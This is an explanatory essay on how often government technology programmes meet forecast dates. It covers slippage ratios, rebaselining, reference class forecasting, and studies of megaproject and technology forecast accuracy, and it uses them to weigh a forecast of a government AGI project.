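# How often government technology programmes arrive when forecast, and what the record implies for a government AGI project

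## What is being predicted and how a prediction is scored

Governments set dates for their large technology programmes, and people outside government predict when such programmes will begin or deliver. A national technology programme is one that a government starts, pays for and directs to obtain a stated technical capability, such as an atomic bomb, a Moon landing or a vaccine. Some forecasters expect the next one to aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". How much weight such a date deserves depends partly on how accurate earlier dates of this kind have been.

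Aschenbrenner made a launch forecast, a prediction that a government will start a given programme by a given date. A sponsor's schedule is the delivery date announced by those who run or fund a programme. For example, British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on condition that a transcontinental railway reach the west coast by 1881, and the government that accepted this date was also responsible for getting the line built. An outside estimate is a delivery date predicted by people who do not run the programme, such as intelligence analysts estimating when a rival state will have a nuclear bomb.

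Sponsors' and outsiders' predictions go wrong in different ways. A sponsor knows the plan in detail and wants money for it, while an outsider often knows little about the plan and relies on how long such things usually take. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found that students underestimated how long their own tasks would take, while observers overestimated how long other people would take. The study tested students rather than government agencies, but it suggests that an outsider's estimate shouldn't be corrected by an error measured on sponsors' schedules, because the correction could go in the wrong direction.

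### Starting and finishing

A programme delivers by year Y only if a government starts it early enough and it then finishes in the time left:

P(delivered by Y) = P(launched in time) × P(finished by Y, given that launch)

A programme launches "in time" if it can still finish by its target date, Y. For example, if a hypothetical programme had to launch by the end of 2029 to finish by the end of 2032, a launch in 2030 would be too late.

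| Launch year | Chance of launch in that year | Chance of finishing by end of 2032 after that launch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| 2029 | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| All three | 50% | 40% (20 ÷ 50) | 20% |

The chance of a launch in time is 50%, and the chance of delivery is 20%. The chance of delivery also depends on when the launch happens. If the whole 50% fell in 2029, the chance of delivery would drop to 10%.

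Records of late projects bear only on the second factor, because they cover only projects that were started. To estimate the first factor, a forecaster needs a launch rate, which is the chance per year that a government starts a programme of a given kind. Estimating this rate requires counting the years in which governments considered such a programme but didn't start one. At a launch rate of 10% a year, the chance of a start within three years is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The formula covers only delivery by the programme itself. If a private company reaches the same capability first, a forecast about the technology may be correct even though the forecast about the programme is wrong.

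### Baselines and the slippage ratio

A project's delay depends on which schedule it is measured against. Auditors use the baseline, which is the approved schedule. *NASA* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that senior officials at the space agency approve a baseline only after a preliminary design review. Of the 36 major projects GAO covered, 17 had not reached that point. Dates that officials gave the public before then are not counted when the official delay is calculated. The baseline also includes spare time beyond the project manager's target date, so a project can miss that date and still be on schedule.

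The slippage ratio is the time a programme actually took divided by the time predicted, both counted from the date of the forecast. A programme that was predicted to take five years and took eight has a ratio of 1.6. Canada's railway took 14 years instead of 10, which gives 1.4. The Sydney Opera House was forecast in 1957 to be complete early in 1963 but opened in 1973, which gives a ratio between 2.5 and 3.

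The ratio of actual to forecast duration allows a two-year project to be compared with a twenty-year one. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) recommended a similar measure for costs in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the Pentagon's research agency. They wrote that development projects in different technologies may seem too different to compare in dollars, but that percentage overruns show how realistic the planning was, which can be compared across projects. The ratio exaggerates small errors in short forecasts (a one-month job that takes three months scores 3.0), so it should be reported with the length of the forecast.

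Rebaselining means replacing a missed schedule with a new official one, which resets the measured delay. Suppose that in year four the sponsors of the five-year programme move its finish date to year eight, and it finishes then. It took the four further years that the new schedule predicted, a ratio of 1.0, but its ratio against the original schedule is still 1.6 (eight years against a predicted five). NASA's X-59, an experimental quiet supersonic aircraft, first flew in October 2025, a year after its revised baseline date and, according to GAO, more than three and a half years after the original one.

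The effect can extend across a whole department. According to GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), 18 of 19 major programmes at the Department of Homeland Security were meeting their current baselines in September 2025. Fifteen of the 19 had revised those baselines, and eleven had done so at least three times. The 18 include the Polar Security Cutter, a Coast Guard icebreaker whose lead ship is now due nine years later than first planned.

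Managers do have legitimate reasons to set a new baseline. GAO's *Information Technology* (2008) drew on a survey of 180 federal IT projects and estimated that agencies had rebaselined 48% of all their major ones. The most common reasons were changes in requirements, objectives or scope (55%) and changes in funding (44%). A target that everyone knows is unachievable doesn't help the people doing the work. But a forecast should still be judged against the date people gave when they made it. Congress eventually made the Pentagon report cost growth against the original baseline as well as the current one. Delays can also be hidden without rebaselining. In its 2026 review of weapons programmes, GAO found some that kept their delivery dates fixed while interim milestones slipped.

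### What counts as finished

A programme that never finishes has no slippage ratio, so averages tend to leave it out. In their first study, Buehler and colleagues asked 37 students when they would hand in their theses. The average prediction was 33.9 days and the average outcome was 55.5, a ratio of 1.6, but the average outcome excludes four students who still had not submitted when the records stopped two semesters later. The study also reports that 29.7% of students finished by the date they had called most likely. That is 11 of all 37, so this figure counts the four as misses.

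Official accounts also drop discontinued programmes. NASA discontinued Block 1B, a more powerful version of its Moon rocket, in 2026, so GAO will leave Block 1B's projected overruns out of later totals.

Leaving out cancelled programmes makes forecasts look more accurate than they were, as an invented example shows. Ten programmes are each due in five years. Six finish, with ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0, and governments cancel the other four. Among the finishers, the average ratio is 1.5 and one in six was on time. Among all ten, one in ten was on time, and the median ratio is 1.9 if the cancelled programmes are ranked as later than every finisher. The four forecasts failed even if cancelling was the right decision in each case. A programme still running after its forecast date also counts as a miss, though its final ratio is unknown, and one whose date is still ahead has no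 score yet.

What counts as finishing a programme can change after the forecast is made. The Sydney Opera House opened as a scaled-down version of the building in the estimates. In February 2026 NASA gave the name Artemis III to a newly added mission and moved the first landing to Artemis IV, so a prediction that Artemis III will fly by some date can now come true without anyone landing on the Moon. Changes of scope can also make a schedule look worse than it was. The Coast Guard's National Security Cutter programme moved its date for full capability from September 2014 to September 2027. GAO attributes the delay partly to Congress directing the programme to buy eleven ships instead of eight.

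Whether a forecast of a government AGI project counts as correct can depend on how the project is defined. In the strict sense, it is one in which a state decides when to train AGI-level systems and controls the result. Aschenbrenner's forecast allows for a looser arrangement, like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A set of large defence contracts might be enough to make the forecast true on that looser reading, but would not be on the strict one.

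### Why schedules run short

Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even when they have seen many earlier ones run late. They proposed that this happens because planners think through the parts of the current project and neglect the distribution of outcomes in similar ones. Each possible disturbance, such as a strike, a late delivery or bad weather, is unlikely, but there are many of them. With ten independent disturbances at 10% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%. Adding some slack seldom fixes the estimate, because the planner starts from the original figure and adjusts it too little.

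The thesis students were asked when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave. Their ordinary predictions were still informative, because students who predicted longer times tended to take longer (the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77). A biased schedule can therefore be useful if one knows roughly how much to lengthen it.

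Unlike the planning fallacy, which is an innocent mistake, strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate and systematic distortion of information for strategic purposes, such as winning funds (Flyvbjerg 2021, *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*). Much of the direct evidence is testimony. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg 2005) quotes a British transport planner who knew that budgets were too low and found it hard to tell the politicians. It also retells a case from the American planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which a county supervisor wanted 12,000 to 15,000 daily riders on a proposed streetcar extension but the planner's careful estimate was 2,000 to 3,000. These accounts concern costs and passenger numbers. The motive would apply equally to dates, though the interviews do not show it.

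In 2003, Flyvbjerg argued publicly with Kahneman and Dan Lovallo over whether optimism or deliberate distortion matters more. Flyvbjerg held that professionals learn, so optimism alone would have faded over the decades, yet cost estimates had not improved in seventy years. Kahneman and Lovallo replied that experts often fail to learn from their own or other people's mistakes. A survey by Buehler and colleagues gives this reply some support, because students said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected, even though they had no funding to win. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman eventually agreed that both explanations matter, and that deliberate distortion matters more as money and political pressure increase, which are both near their highest in national technology programmes.

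### Reference class forecasting

The standard remedy skips the question of motive and goes straight to outcomes. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out reference class forecasting in three steps:

1. Identify a reference class, a set of past projects similar enough to the present one to learn from and numerous enough to support statistics.
2. Establish how outcomes were distributed in that class.
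3. Compare the present project with the distribution to find its most likely outcome.

For a yes-or-no outcome such as cancellation, the second step gives a base rate, which is the share of cases in which the outcome happened.

Kahneman gives an example of the method from his own experience. Members of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had already known this when he made his first estimate but had not used it. The team carried on and finished eight years later, a slippage ratio of at least 3.2.

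Kahneman and Tversky proposed a five-step version that lets the forecaster use some knowledge of the particular case. The forecaster makes an intuitive estimate, judges how well such estimates usually predict outcomes, and moves the estimate toward the class average, moving it further if such estimates predict poorly. Suppose similar programmes took eight years on average and the team estimates five. If the team's estimates deserve a weight of 0.3, the corrected figure is 8 + 0.3 × (5 − 8), or 7.1 years. With a weight of zero, it would be the class average of eight years.

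Every later step depends on the first, choosing a reference class, and the method is weak there because the choice can decide the forecast. Kahneman and Tversky illustrated the difficulty with a forecast of a book's sales, which could be based on the author's other books, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. A broader class gives more reliable statistics, but its members are less similar to the book in question. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) quotes Lovallo and Kahneman's remark that finding the right class "involves both art and science", and criticises earlier work that divided company growth rates into 55 classes without justifying or testing the division.

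For AGI, the choice can move a date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the researcher Tom Davidson's method, which treats the search for AGI as a series of trials and estimates the chance of success from the record of other technologies. The results depend heavily on what counts as one trial. The method's central estimates fall around the middle of the century under the base assumptions, and as early as the 2030s if the forecaster allows for the rapid growth of computation in AI research.

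A forecaster can also reject every reference class by declaring the project unlike anything before it. Flyvbjerg calls this uniqueness bias, but concedes that the right class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky went further, describing the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an essentially unique problem with little or no relevant record to consult. Forecasting a government AGI project may be more like that than like forecasting a railway. The practical safeguard is to write down the rule for choosing cases before looking up their outcomes, then check whether a different rule changes the answer.

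## How often large public projects finish on schedule

The broadest reference class for a government programme is large projects of every kind. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues have collected data on more than 16,000 of them, from roads and dams to computer systems and Olympic Games, going back to 1910. In a summary of their book *How Big Things Get Done* for the Next Big Idea Club, Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report that nearly 48% of the projects finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% did both and delivered the expected benefits.

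The 8.5% counts only projects that met both their budgets and their schedules. The summary gives no figure for projects that overspent but finished on time. Among projects that kept to their budgets, about 18% (8.5 ÷ 48) also kept to their schedules. Projects that overspent were probably no more likely to finish on time, since delay usually costs money. If so, between 8.5% and 18% of all the projects finished on time.

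### Cost overruns by type of project

The database holds schedules as well as costs, but its most detailed recent breakdown covers only costs. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared actual with estimated costs, adjusted for inflation, for 11,011 projects in 126 countries. They took each estimate from the final investment decision, when the owner commits to building. Nine of their 23 project types show the range:

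| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Defence | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

IT and road projects make up two thirds of the sample, so an average over the whole sample mostly reflects those two types. Defence and aerospace projects, which are more like most national technology programmes, number 212, or 2% of the sample.

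Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the differences to modularity. A solar farm repeats one small unit thousands of times, so its builders get practice and their mistakes stay small, while the builders of a nuclear plant do many things only once. Their statistical test of this explanation is weak, because the four types they classed as fully modular were the four with the lowest overruns in their table, but the ranking does not depend on the explanation.

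Averages like these depend heavily on a small number of very large overruns. The distribution of overruns has a fat tail, meaning that extreme results are far more common than in a bell curve. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of the book, reports that the 18% of IT projects with overruns above 50% exceeded their budgets by 447% on average. Since the average for all IT projects is 73%, the other 82% must have averaged roughly 10% under budget. *Big is Fragile* (2016) found a similar pattern in 245 large dams, which cost 96% more than estimated on average. The median overrun was only 27%, but one dam in ten cost more than three times its estimate.

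Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the tail with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of projects whose cost ratio (actual cost divided by estimated cost) exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller α means a fatter tail. They estimated α at 2.63 for the modular types and 0.97 for all the others, so doubling x divides the share by about 6 for modular projects but only about 2 for the rest. If 10% of the rest cost more than twice their estimates, about 5% would cost more than four times their estimates and 2.6% more than eight times.

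When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, and the average of a sample tends to keep rising as researchers add projects. Actual overruns are limited because funders run out of money or patience. But a planner who simply adds the average past overrun to a budget still gets little protection against the worst cases. The cost figures don't show whether delays have equally fat tails.

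### Projects measured by delay

The Victorian Government's *International Major Infrastructure Projects Benchmarking Review* (2021), prepared by the Boston Consulting Group, examined 379 completed road, rail, hospital, school and prison projects in 14 countries outside Australia. About a third of the transport projects finished late, and those overran their schedules by 35% on average. Across all the transport projects, the average schedule overrun was 12%, a slippage ratio of roughly 1.1. For hospitals, schools and prisons it was 9%. Cost overruns were more common and larger, with 53% of the transport projects over budget and an average cost overrun of 28% across all of them.

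This is a much better record than the one Flyvbjerg found, partly because of how the consultants defined lateness. They counted a project as late only if it finished more than six months after the first date the government had publicly committed to. If the announcement gave only a year, they counted completion in any later year as late. Their sample also contains no computer systems, reactors or Olympic Games.

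The sample also contains no unfinished projects. The consultants began with about 5,300 candidates, of which about 3,800 were still in design or construction, and later dropped 187 completed projects for lack of published information. Badly delayed projects are more likely to be unfinished when someone draws a sample, so the true share of late projects was probably higher than a third.

Transport projects above $5 billion overran their budgets by 77% on average, compared with 26% for those between $500 million and $1 billion. Many national technology programmes would be in the group above $5 billion.

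### American weapons and spacecraft

Weapons programmes resemble national technology programmes more closely than roads do, because the government is often buying something that doesn't exist yet. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the costliest weapons programmes at the Pentagon, which plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion on them. They include 75 major programmes, 23 on a faster route intended to take five years, and six that have yet to start on a formal route. The major programmes are now expected to take an average of more than 12 years from start to first usable capability.

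Of the 75 major weapons programmes, 43 have delivered a first capability, after 11 years on average. Another 17 expect to take 12.4 years on average, and the remaining 15 have either no reported date or a classified one. The average across the 60 programmes with dates is about 11.4 years. This average measures total duration, not delay, so a programme that planned to take 12 years and did so adds as much to it as one that planned to take six and took 12. A forecaster can use these figures to estimate how long a weapons programme will take, but not to calculate a slippage ratio.

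The 12-year figure is probably too low, since it omits six programmes that have not yet set new delivery dates, most of them because of long delays. Of the 32 major programmes that GAO examined closely, two officially postponed their first capability by more than a year, compared with six the year before. But eight others postponed tests or production decisions that normally come before delivery, so further delays are likely.

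*Weapon Systems Acquisition* (GAO, 2026) describes actual delays in individual programmes but gives no average. The Pentagon completed the original development of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, more than a decade late. Five Navy shipbuilding programmes each have at least one ship running 42 months or more behind its contracted delivery date. In April 2026 the Space Force cancelled OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion. GAO chose these cases to illustrate waste, so they show how long delays can become but not how common they are.

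Unproven technology accounts for part of the delays, and five-year schedules have been more realistic for programmes that use proven parts. Of the 40 programmes that took the faster route between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with technologies that GAO considered immature. Nine programmes that began with several immature technologies made limited progress in developing them. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, reached full production within five years.

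NASA's major projects have a better record. In July 2026, GAO counted 14 years of accumulated delay across 18 projects in development, an average of about nine months each. Only two had slipped further in the past year, by one month each, and a probe called IMAP had launched three months early. Three projects account for 9.5 of the 14 years: the Orion crew capsule, the X-59 aircraft and NISAR, a radar satellite built with India. The other 15 averaged less than four months. Cost overruns are similarly concentrated. In 2025, GAO reported that three of 53 projects accounted for almost half of all overruns since 2009.

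The total delay can fall without any project speeding up. It dropped from 20.9 years in 2023 to 14.5 in 2024, and GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024) attributes the drop mainly to the departure of two projects that were each four years late. Orion, the X-59 and NISAR are now leaving the list too, which will remove another 9.5 years. New projects join with no delay and are unlikely to report overruns in their first year. The latest total may also understate the delay, because NASA was still reviewing the schedules of several Artemis projects after changing its Moon plans.

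### British project ratings

Britain's National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA, 2026) rates how likely each major government project is to meet its objectives on time and within cost, so its annual figures are forecasts rather than records of delay. Of the 189 projects in its portfolio at the end of March 2026, 29 were rated green, 109 amber and 34 red, while 17 were exempt. Amber means that delivery looks feasible despite significant problems. Red means that successful delivery appears unachievable because of major problems, such as with schedule or budget (BCIS, *Most major infrastructure and construction projects require intervention to stay on track*), though NISTA stresses that a red project can still recover.

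Only 17% of the rated projects were green, but many of the amber ones may still finish on time. The ratings could also be too generous. The official responsible for a project supplies its rating unless NISTA has supported or reviewed the project in the past six months, so some ratings are sponsors' own forecasts. A project can also improve its rating by rebaselining, because a later completion date is easier to meet. NISTA notes that programmes are often rated red while they are setting a new baseline.

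The list of projects leaving the portfolio gives more information about outcomes. Of the 42 that left during the year, 26 had reported meeting their objectives, seven had closed early, eight no longer met the criteria for inclusion, and one was replaced by a different project. Of the 33 that either delivered or closed early, seven (about one in five) ended without delivering. A project can meet its objectives after its original date, so the share that succeeded on schedule may be much smaller than four in five. Future ratings won't be directly comparable, because NISTA cut the portfolio to about 80 projects in April 2026.

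### The dispute over the "iron law"

Flyvbjerg calls the general pattern the "iron law of megaprojects", which he sums up as "over budget, over time, over and over again". Other researchers dispute the evidence for it, partly because the database's owners haven't published the list of projects, so outsiders can't check it. Chapman (2024) responded in *Project delivery performance* with a set that anyone can check, all 138 major road schemes completed in England between 2001 and 2016. The typical scheme cost 2.4% more than forecast, while the typical scheme in the later half of the period cost 6% less.

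Chapman also objects to using the mean, which a few extreme cases can pull upward, and prefers the median. In a study of 620 Norwegian road projects, the mean cost overrun was 7.9% but the median was only 2.0%. The median describes the ordinary project better, but it does not measure the risk of a disaster, which a government also needs to know before it commits money.

The English results are closer to Flyvbjerg's than they first appear. Only 42% of the schemes finished on or under budget, compared with 48% in Flyvbjerg's database, but the English overruns were mostly small. Roads are also among the better performers in Flyvbjerg's figures, and England's success with them provides little evidence about reactors or new software. Chapman's study, like most of this literature, covers costs but not delays.

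Flyvbjerg and colleagues think any bias in their sample makes projects look better than they are. Organisations that keep good records and agree to share them tend to be better managed, so the projects missing from the database probably did worse. This is plausible, but outsiders can't test it without the data.

The critics also disagree with Flyvbjerg about the baseline. Flyvbjerg measures from the decision to build, while Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two construction researchers, favour the contract price, which owners agree later. The same choice could greatly change how late a project appears. Suppose a government announces a project for 2030, approves it with a date of 2032, signs a contract for 2033 and receives the finished work in 2034. The project is four years late against the announced date, two years late against the approved date and one year late against the contract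 date.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues defend using the decision to build as the baseline because it shows whether the people who made the decision were well informed. They add that contract prices have their own bias, because bidders may quote too little to win. A public forecast often predates both the decision and the contract, so neither is quite the right baseline for scoring it.

Researchers also disagree about what causes delays and cost overruns. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) describes one school that blames changes in a project's scope and another, led by Flyvbjerg, that blames optimism and deception. It places Love closer to the first. In *Five Things You Should Know About Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui by setting out five points of good practice, including the use of reference class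 forecasting, and accusing the two critics of violating all five. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui replied in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019) that the case for the planning fallacy rests on "methodological artifacts".

For a forecaster, the cause of delays matters mainly when a new programme differs from past ones. A programme with one fixed goal should slip less than average if changes of scope cause most delays, but a fixed goal offers little protection if the cause is optimism and salesmanship. Flyvbjerg's critics mostly dispute the size and causes of overruns, and don't claim that large projects usually go well. Chapman complains that even Ika and Pinto, who have both published criticism of Flyvbjerg's claims, wrote in 2022 that projects tend to suffer "time and cost overruns, business case failures, stakeholder disappointments".

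### ITER and the moving baseline

NISAR's record resembles that of the X-59. NISAR launched more than two and a half years after its original baseline date but only nine months after its revised one. According to GAO, a six-month delay leads NASA to "replan" a project without changing its baseline. NASA sets a new baseline if development costs grow by 30% or a senior official decides that other events justify it.

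ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has gone through this process over two decades. It is an international programme whose partners are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. For years its main public milestone was "first plasma", when the machine would first produce the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place. The figures in the last column below are based on the reactor starting operation in 2034, as its managers proposed in 2024.

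| Year of the schedule | First plasma due | Years ahead | Slippage ratio if operation starts in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 2034 (start of research operation) | 10 | 1.0 |

ITER is 18 years late against its first schedule, nine years late against its 2016 schedule, and on time against its 2024 schedule. Each start date was nine or ten years away when the managers chose it. After 18 years of work, the start of operation was as far away in 2024 as it had been in 2006.

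Part of the nine-year slip reflects a more demanding target. Under the 2016 schedule, first plasma would have been a brief, low-power test of an incomplete machine. The 2024 plan dropped that test and scheduled a later start with more of the reactor installed.

A steadier measure is the start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel ITER needs to reach its main goal of producing far more fusion power than goes into heating the plasma. The 2010 schedule put this in 2027, the 2016 schedule in 2035 and the 2024 schedule in 2039. The delay since the 2010 schedule is therefore 12 years, and the slippage ratio is 1.7 (29 years instead of 17, counting from 2010). This ratio is provisional because it assumes ITER will meet the 2039 date.

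### Programmes that the samples miss

All these samples begin after a government has made some commitment. Flyvbjerg and colleagues start counting at the final investment decision, and the Victorian Government's consultants looked only at completed projects. Neither sample includes a programme that a president announces but the legislature never funds, even though the announced date was wrong. They also omit programmes that officials study for ten years and then drop. A slippage ratio from these samples therefore can't correct a launch forecast.

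Political decisions can also end programmes already under way. In its fiscal year 2026 budget request, the White House proposed cancelling 19 of NASA's 36 major projects, but Congress largely kept the agency's funding level. If Congress had agreed to the cancellations, more than half of the projects could have missed their dates for reasons unrelated to engineering, and a slippage ratio calculated from the remaining projects would have left out the cancelled ones.

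Secret programmes are also missing from public audits. GAO's spending totals exclude classified weapons programmes, which account for a substantial part of military spending. Some programmes that GAO does include have classified delivery dates, including the E-130J, a Navy communications aircraft. Secret programmes might keep to their schedules better if governments give them priority, or worse if fewer people are in a position to question the dates. Public audits cannot show whether either is true. This uncertainty affects any forecast that a government will build AGI in secret.

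## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Many technology forecasts come from outside government, before anyone has approved a plan or budget, so records of public projects can't show how accurate these forecasts are. Several researchers have measured this by collecting old predictions and checking whether they came true.

### Forecasts of ten years or more

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked predictions from 16 documents that governments, UN agencies and research institutes had published since the 1960s. The predictions were for at least ten years ahead, and their subjects included population, the economy and energy as well as technology. Mullins could establish the outcome of 435 of the 761 usable predictions.

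A forecast counted as a hit if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1990 about the year 2000, that meant between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) were hits. The hit rate was 37% for technology forecasts and 18% for economic forecasts, which did worst.

| Forecasting method | Forecasts checked | Documents | Hits |
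|---|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 80 | 3 | 48% |
| Extending trends by judgement | 37 | 1 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 109 | 5 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 4 | 30% |
| Expert survey | 61 | 1 | 16% |

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Mullins concluded that extending trends works better than asking experts, but the comparison draws on very few documents. Almost all the expert forecasts came from a 1964 survey by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. All the forecasts that extended trends by judgement came from one NASA report of 1976. The subject of a forecast may matter as much as the method, since another NASA document, *Outlook for Space*, scored 68% by extending measured trends, while a UN report on agriculture scored 20% with the same general method.

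Mullins also compared the forecasts with random guessing, assuming that an event is equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year period. A forecast t years ahead has a window of 1 + 0.6t years, so a random guess has a (1 + 0.6t) ÷ 59 chance of being right. That chance is 12% at ten years and 38% at 36 years. The average over horizons of one to 36 years is 21%, which Mullins used as the benchmark.

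Mullins's test doesn't show that expert surveys beat guessing, although Mullins concluded that every method did. Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for strong evidence that it was worse. With outliers removed, the expert forecasts scored 17%, slightly below the benchmark. The gap was small enough to be bad luck, but that doesn't show that the experts did better than guessing.

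The benchmark also obscures how much the forecasters' advantage over guessing shrank as forecasts got longer. The advantage was large at ten years and had mostly gone beyond 20. Hit rates hardly changed, at 34% for ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20, but the window for counting a hit grew from three years either side at ten years to nine years either side at thirty. On Mullins's assumptions, guesses would therefore score about 12%, 17% and 31% in those three groups.

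An earlier study that Mullins co-wrote, *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and colleagues, 2013), applied the same 30% rule to about 300 technology forecasts and found a steeper decline. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report the 2013 study's hit rates as 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Fye and colleagues treated forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14% is best compared with Mullins's 33% for 11 to 20 years. Because both studies used the same rule, the difference between 14% and 33% must come mainly from which forecasts each one collected.

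### Early, late and never

Mullins found that long-range forecasts were about equally likely to be too early or too late. The typical forecast missed by several years, but because the early and late misses roughly cancelled out, the average error for most methods was within a year and a half of zero.

This result covers only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, because an error in years can be calculated only for events with a known date of occurrence. Many of the other forecasts were for technologies that had not appeared when Mullins checked, and all of these were too optimistic. Including them would shift the result toward technologies arriving later than forecast, though by an unknown number of years.

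In the RAND survey, 19 of the forecasts that came true had a usable date, and those events arrived an average of six years earlier than predicted. But many of the other events its experts forecast did not happen.

Some of the early arrivals also count as early only if the forecasts are interpreted generously. The survey forecast that regional weather control would be past the experimental stage by 2000. Mullins dated its arrival to 1971, when a rain-making programme began in Texas, although scientists still dispute whether such programmes work. Mullins then dropped this forecast from the statistics as an outlier. Mullins also dropped a prediction of lightweight rocket weapons for 1984, which the bazooka had arguably fulfilled in 1942, 22 years before the prediction was made.

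### Computing compared with everything else

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) contains one of the best-known sets of technology forecasts, a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized".

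About 45% of the predictions passed. The best-rated included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite television broadcast directly to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, cheap and reasonably effective missile defence, and mining and excavation with nuclear explosives. When the book came out, the American government was running a nuclear excavation programme, Project Plowshare, which it ended in 1977.

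*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) concludes that Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. Fewer than half of their 100 main forecasts came true. Yet they wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each innovation was very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. The book's next list suggests that "very likely" meant more than merely probable. It gives 25 "less likely" possibilities, described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Those odds, between 1:5 and 5:1, correspond to chances between 17% and 83%. If the 100 main forecasts were likelier than those, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of them more than 83%.

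About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright's explanation was that computers and communications had already been getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend.

Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in military technology. They collected 81 predictions for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a war novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit if it existed in part. The average score was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, command systems and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. Weapons aimed at visible targets, such as lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored 0.50.

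These scores probably overstate the forecasters' accuracy. Kott and Perconti left out predictions that were too vague to judge, as most such studies do, and didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee. They also rewrote conditional predictions as unconditional ones, which biases the scores downward, because a forecaster who wrote that something might be possible if research went well got no credit for the caution.

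*The Accuracy of Technological Forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined 1,556 public predictions by Americans about 18 technologies and their effects. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical experts did at best slightly better than other people, and experts in the technology in question had no clear advantage. Predictions about a technology's social and political effects were less accurate than those about the technology itself.

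Specialists have done better on a question closer to national programmes. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and colleagues, 2023) examined probabilities that forecasters gave in 1988 and 1997 for events over the following five, ten and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. So expert knowledge can help forecast at least some kinds of government decision.

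### Why the scores can't be compared

The studies give hit rates from 14% to 76%, but they counted different things.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | 1,556, made 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or being fulfilled | Under half |
| Albright | 100, for 2000 | Judges' average rating | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, mostly up to 20 years ahead | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
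| Mullins | 435, ten years or more ahead | Within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
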